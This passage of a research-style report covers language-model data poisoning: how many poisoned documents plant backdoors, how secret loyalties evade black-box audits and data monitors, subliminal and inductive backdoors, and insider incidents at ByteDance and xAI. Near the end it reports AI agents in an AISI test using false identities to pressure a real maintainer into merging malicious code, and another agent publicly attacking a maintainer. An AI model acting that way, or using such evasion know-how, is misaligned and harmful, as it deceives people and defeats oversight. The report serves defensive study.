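Clean training can also help the attacker for a while. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also set off the German text, which would make a tester more likely to find the backdoor by chance. A short period of clean training removed most of these responses, while the real trigger still often worked.

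The order of the data mattered in fine-tuning too. When all the poison came first, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced its success to nearly zero. At least 100 poisoned examples at the end worked well, but much less so if the learning rate fell towards zero as training finished, as it does in many training runs. The main experiment scattered the poison at random, which is a reasonable model of web pages planted by an outsider, who doesn't control when they appear in training. It is a weaker model of an insider who might choose the timing.

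Souly and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a backdoor lasts through training as an assistant. They trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on Pythia. This is encouraging, but the examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't write such examples on purpose. Normal safety training might oppose some payloads by accident, since it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That may be why, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor lasted and the one that switched off refusals mostly did not. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown an attack that lasts through realistic training of an assistant.

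### How many documents a reviewer would have to read

Suppose an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens. The largest corpus in the experiment then had about 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, or roughly one in a million. If a reviewer reads *n* documents at random, the chance that none of them is poisoned is

(1 − 250 / 260,000,000)ⁿ

A sample of 10,000 documents, which would take one person about a month to read at a document a minute, has a 1% chance of containing any poison. To raise the chance to 95%, the reviewer would need to read about 3.1 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus. This would take one person about 26 years. A large company could pay 26 people to do it in a year, and a program could do it much faster.

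Finding one poisoned document would probably be enough to start a search for others like it. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned document on sight. Hundreds of random tokens after a normal opening are fairly conspicuous, though the web contains a lot of broken text. A reviewer who recognised only one in ten would need a sample ten times larger. The sample would also have to grow with the corpus. In FineWeb2, which has 5 billion documents, a reviewer would need to read about 60 million to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one of 250 poisoned documents.

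The amount of work an attacker must do depends on how the documents get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when an attacker tries to post a comment on someone else's web page, the comment has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. An outsider who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore have to target about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage. Someone with write access to the corpus would have to add only 250 files.

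### An agent backdoor that needed far more

The main contrary result came a year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to produce a more dangerous behaviour in a model that acts as an agent, meaning that it runs commands on a user's computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also took part in the 2025 experiment.

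The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, an English-language relative of FineWeb2, and poisoned only this stage. The poison then had to last through three clean stages: training on example conversations, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

They used two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and a kind of file path that might already be on the target's machines. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The table gives their results for the largest model after all three stages, beside the result for gibberish. The last column applies the sampling calculation, again assuming 1,000 tokens per ordinary document.

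| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Result | Documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Rare string | 250 | Gibberish in all three runs | 3.1 million |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | File path | 250 | 0% of prompts | 1.2 million |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% | 120,000 |
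| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% | 6,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% | 600 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | File path | About 500,000 | 92.7% | 600 |

With 250 documents, the attack also failed on both smaller models and with both triggers. The 92.7% success rate required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, the same share Zhang and colleagues used. The rate was also higher because the agent had 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it issued the command about half the time.

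The number of documents in the last two rows helps a defender, because a reviewer who reads 600 random documents will probably see one of the planted ones. It is less certain that the reviewer would notice it, because Hu and colleagues wrote the documents as ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as if it were a fact. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent, which would be easier to filter, were much less effective, at 3.2% compared with 92.7% with the file-path trigger.

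The result limits what can be concluded from the 2025 paper, which leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason for the different results. Hu and colleagues tested a different behaviour and gave the model much more training afterwards. Their planted documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 in the 2025 paper.

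Their results also don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters. They planted 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger in three corpora of different sizes, one for each model. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model had averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many documents in a bigger corpus. Each of these runs used only one random seed, and at the higher dose the same setup had given anything from 0.3% to 9.4% depending on the seed. The safest reading is that the success of a weak backdoor of this kind depends largely on chance.

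The 2025 paper reported that alignment training nearly removed such backdoors, although Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they last through later training. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence that the backdoors last, at least at high doses, because it covered the whole sequence of training stages.

### More clean data does not always help

Fine-tuning experiments from 2026 mostly support a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, though a higher one than experiments found in 2025. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers tried to plant a hidden tool call (an action that an agent takes through another program). They used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded,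 even one where they made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the share of poisoned examples changed.

In these runs, the attacker also needed enough clean data. Without it, the model made the call whether or not the trigger was present, which is easy to notice. *SilentCall* therefore describes a narrow window for the attack, with enough poisoned data to install the backdoor but no more poisoned data than clean data.

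*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found a similarly sharp threshold for a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. The backdoor emerged between 640 and 832 examples and worked every time by 896. At about 1,000 examples, the model also produced the payload on 21% of inputs without the trigger, but this fell to 1% at 16,000. The researchers conclude that the number of examples an attacker needs depends on how complex the behaviour is. The 50 to 90 examples that sufficed on GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this conclusion only loosely, because the models and training settings also differed.

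Tejedor and colleagues hoped that clean answers to the same questions would offset a poisoned dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where such answers made the poison stronger. In one, they fine-tuned small models on 600 answers that gave a user called Michael bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. The models then adopted a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 answers that gave other users current bird names, the share rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another, but stayed low for other users.

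Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the old names always appear with both a bird question and the name Michael, so that data doesn't show which of the two triggers the old-fashioned manner. The clean data contains the bird questions without the manner, which leaves the name as the explanation. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100 old names instead of 600, and the same total amount of data, the share in the second model was only 7.7%.

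The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it. A web corpus is mostly unrelated text, so the effect may not appear in pretraining at all. But someone who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the dataset is safe.

The share of poison does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ the relative rise in perplexity, their results approximately follow

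Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. In this case a fixed number of bad documents does less damage as the corpus grows. Somebody who wants to make a model worse at everything, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, therefore has to corrupt far more text than somebody who wants a hidden response to one string.

### Models at the frontier

No published experiment has repeated this test on a model near the size of those that leading companies released in 2026. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion and describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. Model size made almost no difference to the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiment. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, with the poison held at 0.1% of the same corpus, success with the file-path trigger rose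 from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Both results suggest that size alone won't protect a large model, but we can't tell from either how many documents an attacker would need.

All of this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating such demonstrations as a sign that any particular released model is malicious.

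Current training also has more stages than the experiments covered. Hu and colleagues note that developers increasingly add mid-training on selected data, and that nobody knows whether this changes how well poison persists. If the selected data is clean, mid-training may weaken a backdoor from the web text, as further clean training did in Pythia. If the selected data is poisoned, the model trains on the poison late and in a much smaller corpus, with less clean training left to weaken it.

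## What inspection of poisoned training data catches

An attacker has a good opportunity to poison the data that a developer selects for the late stages of training, but there is far less of it than web text, so people and programs can inspect it more thoroughly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger (May 2026), tested what such an inspection would find. Most of the paper concerns a more complicated hidden behaviour than the fixed-phrase backdoor, which it includes only for comparison.

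Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model behaved normally unless the user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help one particular politician, whom the paper does not name. In that case, it encouraged the user to act on them. Each model did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty, because the model favours a person only in one kind of situation.

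### Questioning the finished models

Lamerton and Roger first audited the models as someone who could talk to a model but not examine its weights. They used five techniques, ranging from asking the model whom it served to writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue. They repeated the audit at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 per model at each level. The last column covers three more 7-billion-parameter models, which they trained on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned.

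| What the auditors knew | Three main models | Three models with diluted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Also whom the model favours, but not what activates the loyalty | 3–6% | 0–1% |
| Both | 5–17% | 1–4% |

Auditors who knew exactly what kind of user triggered the behaviour found nothing unless they also knew the politician's name. When they knew the name but not the trigger, their most successful technique, asking directly, worked in at most 5 of 30 attempts on any of the main models. When they knew both, it worked in at most 10 of 30. The diluted models were even harder to catch, although they showed loyalty to the politician in 55% to 65% of the test conversations designed to bring it out.

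False confessions made the work harder, because a model asked leading questions will often invent a hidden objective that fits what the questioner suggests. Lamerton and Roger had an AI judge look for real confessions and warned it about invented ones, but when they read the 106 answers it had marked as real, they rejected 35.

Lamerton and Roger also tried Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI system holds long conversations with another. At the first four levels of knowledge, Petri's scores for the loyal models were about the same as for the originals. With full knowledge, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main models. But it appeared in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before they had trained it, presumably because that model went along with almost any extreme request. An auditor without the original for comparison could easily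 have attributed the behaviour to the training.

Swapping the name worked better. Lamerton and Roger questioned the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, then replaced the real politician with four others. The loyalty showed in 18% of answers about the real politician and 4% to 8% of answers about the others. An auditor could therefore test a list of people and organisations that somebody might want a model to serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the existence of a specific beneficiary a "tractable defensive foothold".

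Searching 100 names and 50 activating conditions this way, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A large AI company could probably afford that, though Lamerton and Roger think that searching even a moderately broad list would cost too much. The bigger difficulty is writing the list of conditions, which might not include the right one. Lamerton and Roger expect methods that look inside the model to do better, but they didn't test any.

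### Reading the data

In their other, much simpler search, they drew 100 random transcripts from each diluted training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The instructions did not mention politicians, loyalties or hidden objectives, so this monitor had less information than any of the auditors.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the search flags. Lamerton and Roger give the precision among transcripts with the top rating, but they don't give recall. A rough estimate of recall is possible because a random sample of 100 transcripts from a set that is 12.5% poisoned should contain about 12 or 13 poisoned ones.

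| Poisoned share of the data | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | About 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | About 50% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | About 30% |

Precision almost certainly fell, although the counts alone are too small to prove it. One hit in three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 6% to 79%. But subtracting the poisoned transcripts from the flagged ones in the table shows that exactly two harmless transcripts got the top rating in every sample, while the amount of poison kept shrinking. The harmless transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, some of which are presumably unpleasant.

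Across the three samples, the monitor gave the top rating to 9 of roughly 22 poisoned transcripts and 6 of roughly 278 harmless ones, or about 40% and 2%. If those rates held for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms, which one person could read in four or five days. If the developer had kept records of who supplied each batch, an investigator could use one confirmed poisoned transcript to find the rest of its batch.

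The same rates would be inadequate for web text. In a corpus of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag about 100 of the poisoned documents and more than 5 million harmless ones. The developer could discard everything flagged without reading it and lose only 2% of the corpus, but about 150 poisoned documents would remain. Hu and colleagues, who built the agent backdoor, conclude that filters need near-perfect recall when so little poison is enough.

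The poison in this experiment was also easy to recognise. It consisted of conversations in which an assistant encouraged extremists, and a single one would alarm most people. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents stated a false technical rule in neutral prose, so a monitor that screens for concerning content would be much less likely to flag them.

### Traits that the text does not show

Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade monitoring of the data altogether. One reason is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. In the usual experiment, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes continuations of number sequences, and a "student" model trains on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the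 student then answers "cat" much more often than before, although the data contained nothing about animals. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, a more worrying trait.

Instructing a model to love cats slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. It usually writes the same digits it would have written anyway, but occasionally picks a different one. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, other researchers found that a student model trained on this teacher's output no longer picks up the trait if training skips those few digits. The student has to imitate the teacher's unusual choices, and one way to do that is to become more like the teacher.

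Nief and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable way to pass on a trait. In their experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers when those instructions matched the ones in training but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model.

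Hu, Koyejo and Potts give a reason for caution about that conclusion. Two models from Meta's Llama family showed almost no subliminal learning under the usual training method, but both showed it under modified versions of that method, one of which didn't use LoRA. So a developer can't assume that data is harmless just because one student model learned nothing from it. All these experiments used fine-tuning, however. Pretraining updates every weight on a huge mixture of text from many sources, and the effect may well be too weak to matter there.

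Traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through prose as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary prose. The share of their answers that named the dolphin rose by 19 percentage points when the prose was unrelated to the teacher's preference for dolphins, and by 18 points when the prose contradicted that preference. Filtering out text about the trait therefore seems insufficient. These students were all built from the same model as the teacher, but other work in 2026 reported that some traits pass between different models and survive filters whose operators know what to look for.

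### Finding a trait without reading for it

Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not work out the trait by reading the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts got the same result when they showed GPT-5.4-mini examples and had it guess the teacher's instructions over many rounds. None of its 20 runs named the right animal, while their own method, which does not depend on the meaning of the text, named it in 18 of 20.

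The method searches for the instruction that best predicts the data. Write *s\** for the instruction the teacher had and L(*s*) for how badly the same model predicts the teacher's answers when its instruction is *s*. Averaged over all the questions,

L(*s*) = H + D(*s\**, *s*)

H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on *s*. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's answers under *s* differ from its answers under *s\**. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of answers have the same probabilities. L is therefore lowest when *s* is the teacher's real instruction. So the data contains the trait, spread over thousands of slightly unusual choices, though no reader could see it.

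In practice, a program can't try every possible instruction, and a dataset is only a sample of what the teacher might have written. The method first adjusts a string of numbers representing an instruction until the string fits the data, then has the model put it into words. From the data of a cat-loving teacher, the method recovered an instruction describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When Hu, Koyejo and Potts mixed unrelated numbers into the data, the method kept identifying the animal until roughly the point where the data stopped changing a student's behaviour.

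The search was less reliable when the trait came from a change inside the teacher instead of an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the candidates included a description that named the animal, but the search selected another. Some descriptions included made-up details, such as a passage about carbohydrates in one meant to describe a flattering assistant. A single instruction may also reflect only the strongest influence in a dataset, so a small amount of poison in a large, varied collection could easily go unnoticed. Hu, Koyejo and Potts studied only datasets that researchers had built to have the effect.

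Several groups are working on alternatives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the direction the data would push a model's weights was correlated with the trait in the teacher, and they think this could help auditors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions a technique for identifying the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset. These methods need a model to measure the data with, and a developer has to decide to run them.

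### Behaviour that no single example states

Text can also mislead a reader without any hidden statistics. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described what they call inductive backdoors, in which a model learns a hidden behaviour by generalising from training examples that are each harmless. In one test, the examples gave biographical details, such as a dog's name, that all fitted Adolf Hitler but did not name him. The model learned to answer as Hitler when a request had a particular format. The researchers also found that a model trained on old-fashioned bird names sometimes took on the manner of the period, an effect that Clarke and colleagues later strengthened by adding clean data.

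*Connecting the Dots* (2024) had already reported that language models can infer a hidden structure from scattered training data and put it into words. Developers are unlikely to train this ability away because it is normally useful, and a model that could only repeat what single documents state would be a poor assistant.

The monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment rated one conversation at a time, so a dog's name would not have looked suspicious. A program that compared documents might notice that unusually many concerned one person's life, but Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, and an attacker could spread the details among other material. Checking the model afterwards may not help either. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced an inductive backdoor in another model and reports that a method that had worked on several ordinary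 backdoors failed on it.

### Unreadable files and readable text

A reviewer who opened one of the binary test files in xz saw meaningless bytes and knew that they had not read it, whereas a reviewer of a poisoned training document understands every sentence and reasonably concludes that it is fine. If the harm lies in a statistical pattern or in a combination of documents, reading more carefully will not change that conclusion.

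The hidden code in xz was also complete, so once Freund had shown where to look, analysts could follow the build script's steps, recover the exact payload and study it like any other program. Subtler kinds of poisoned text contain no such payload. The trait appears only when a particular model trains on the data, and the same data may do nothing to a different model. The xz payload also depended on something outside itself, the altered build script, but somebody could have found and deleted that script, whereas a developer can't delete the model it is training.

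Subliminal learning is probably more useful to an insider than to someone who plants web pages, because the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. An outsider usually doesn't know which model will train on the text. Staff who generate synthetic data work with the company's own models every day.

In both cases, the most promising check is to trace where the material came from. A reviewer of the xz samples could have demanded the program and the seed that supposedly produced them. For synthetic training data, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data. A developer who has recorded that model and its instructions could look for the trait in the model, where it may be much easier to find than in the numbers.

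Provenance records would not expose someone who only chose among genuine documents, because every document would have a true and innocent origin. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested such a case. Selecting 25,000 examples from 740,000 real ones made models more sycophantic or more harmful, although the examples seemed unrelated to either trait. Their method detected the trait for most of the models they tried, and it returned only generic descriptions for a random selection. To catch the person who made the selection, a developer would need a record of who changed the selection rules and a second person to ask why they were changed.

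## Recorded insider acts in AI development

Insiders at AI companies have already made harmful changes that a second person would probably have questioned. In the two best-known cases, they interfered with training jobs at ByteDance and with a chatbot's instructions at xAI. Neither case involved training data, but both give some idea of how insiders misuse their access and how others find out.

### The intern at ByteDance

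ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. A report of a security lapse in its AI department spread on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, on 18 October, and the company issued a statement the next day. The statement accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The intern's team was responsible for the company's advertising technology, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

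Posts online claimed that the sabotage had hit more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used to train models, and had cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated (TechNode, *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, 2024) and said its large language models were unaffected (Digital Watch, *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*). The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) still gives the damage as $10 million. ByteDance denies that figure, which seems to come from the same posts.

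How the intern did it is less clear. According to Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, ByteDance confirmed that the intern had used malicious code. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* reports that the interference lasted nearly two months and that the intern was angry about how the company allocated resources for AI projects. ByteDance has not confirmed the duration or the motive. According to the same report, the intern exploited a vulnerability to reach the model, which would make this partly a break-in and not just a misuse of legitimate access.

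If the report is right, the grievance is an ordinary motive for an insider, but the aim differed from a poisoner's. Someone who poisons a corpus wants the training run to succeed and the model to pass its tests, whereas jobs that fail or give poor results waste colleagues' time until somebody looks for the cause. If stopping visible sabotage took nearly two months, a few altered documents could presumably go unnoticed for much longer. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks on training infrastructure from the scope of their report but consider them quite plausible.

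ByteDance aimed its announced response at the intern, telling industry associations and the intern's university what had happened. TechNode commented that interns often get critical roles in company projects and that the industry urgently needs stronger security procedures.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, in the first half of 2025. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation with its chatbot.

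In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to Newsday, an employee had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. Grok stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation.

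xAI admitted that an employee had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised more checks on employees and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Outsiders can read the published prompts but can't confirm that Grok is running on them, just as the public xz repository didn't show that the released files matched its code.

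In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Stricter review keeps out unapproved changes, but not bad instructions that the company approves. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A reviewer could therefore also misjudge an instruction's effect.

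This case is the closer of the two to xz. Someone with legitimate access avoided review and changed the product for every user with a small piece of text. But a prompt is short and readable, and xAI could undo the damage by deleting a few lines. A developer who finds poisoned documents after training can't delete their effect from the weights and may have to train again. The May change also had no trigger, so Grok gave the planted answer in public to people who had asked about something else, which is probably why the change lasted hours and not months.

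The February change resembled a crude secret loyalty because it protected particular people. Users could find it by asking Grok about those people. Only xAI has said who made the two changes, so outsiders cannot check its claim that nobody senior approved them.

Editing the prompt could also be half of a more serious attack. Banerjee and Aarne note in a footnote that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. The poisoned documents would then have no effect until somebody changed the prompt, much as the xz test files had no effect without the altered build script.

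### The agents that pressed a maintainer

No employee caused the third case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running an exercise in which an AI agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most that the models could do.

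AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. A Mythos 5 agent offered malicious code to a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, much as Kumar and Ens had pressed Collin. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

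AISI noticed the agents' misbehaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI concedes it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding such monitoring and tightening its control of internet access. It also plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

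AISI thinks the agent acted this way to finish its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. AISI could not establish whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real.

A follow-up on 23 October treats the incident as an alignment failure. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most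 prominent in Mythos 5.

In its own analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These figures describe one moment in one unusual test, so they don't measure how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

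The agent failed with the same approach that had helped Jia Tan, most likely because it had no record of useful work. Jia Tan had contributed for more than two years before adding the backdoor. The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that a careful reviewer can stop a stranger, but Collin no longer regarded Jia Tan as a stranger. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases because human vigilance was the only safeguard.

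### Whether agents hold a position like Jia Tan's

In another incident, an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it, according to Anthropic. Both agents were outsiders sending code to a person who could refuse it, as Jia Tan was in 2021.

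AI agents inside AI companies work directly on the product. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. They warn that a model with goals its developer did not intend would probably have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training, unless the developer takes precautions.

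Jia Tan had the right to merge changes and publish releases. A coding agent has neither right if an engineer reads and approves everything it writes. If the engineer approves without reading, the agent can in practice change whatever the engineer can, which may include a data filter or the list of sources for the next training run. Collin knowingly made Jia Tan a maintainer, but some agents have probably already gained this access without anyone deciding to give it to them.

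Having a second agent approve the first one's work may not help much. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

### No confirmed case of a poisoned corpus

None of these is a confirmed case of an employee or data contractor poisoning a frontier model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne don't give one either. Their example of poisoning outside a laboratory is Pliny the Liberator's unconfirmed claim about DeepSeek, which concerns an outsider.

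The lack of a known case of insider poisoning is weak evidence that it has never happened. ByteDance confirmed the sabotage after rumours spread, and xAI explained itself after its chatbot misbehaved in public. A poisoned corpus that worked as intended would cause neither rumours nor public misbehaviour. A company that found planted documents before training could remove them without telling anyone, and if it didn't find them, it would have nothing to report.

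It is also quite possible that nobody has tried. Few people have the necessary access, and most of those who want to harm an AI company or profit from it have easier options. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals who want money off their list of main threats because ransomware or stolen weights would pay better.

### How Banerjee and Aarne rank the threats

Banerjee and Aarne therefore rank the remaining threats by judgement, mainly from each one's motives, abilities and risks. The table summarises their assessment.

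| Who might attack | How likely | How they would get in | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Most likely | Hacking, recruiting staff, compromising suppliers | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Their own access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution, civil liability |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely, with less chance of success than a state | Poisoning public datasets | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution |
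| Misaligned AI agents | Not yet capable, but may be in the near future | Access given to them for their work | Retraining, modification or withdrawal |

The first two rows overlap because a state may recruit an insider, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If Jia Tan worked for a government, the xz attack belongs in both. The lower rating for insiders is therefore best read as applying to people who act on their own. Banerjee and Aarne base the rating for states partly on earlier operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, such as the Triton malware attack. Those operations targeted physical equipment, so they are better evidence of a state's motives and resources than of an interest in training data.

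Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. They expect the temptation to be greatest if a company's models suddenly become much more capable. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because insiders hid software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so that the cars would pass. That deception served the company, whereas an executive who wanted a model's personal loyalty would have to deceive colleagues too.

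They also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with the data and weights and whose actions attract less attention than an executive's. The ByteDance case fits this concern better than the one about executives.

The rating Banerjee and Aarne gave AI agents may need revising. A few months later, a model in AISI's test deceived people for a day and a half. It was pursuing its assigned task rather than a hidden aim of its own, and it failed, but the incident weakens the argument that models can't yet keep up a deception over many steps.

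### What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

Insiders have access to the filters and the post-training data, and, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they know where the company's monitoring has gaps. Insiders may also be the only people who could create a sophisticated secret loyalty, because it might require more precise changes to a model than anyone can make by planting web pages.

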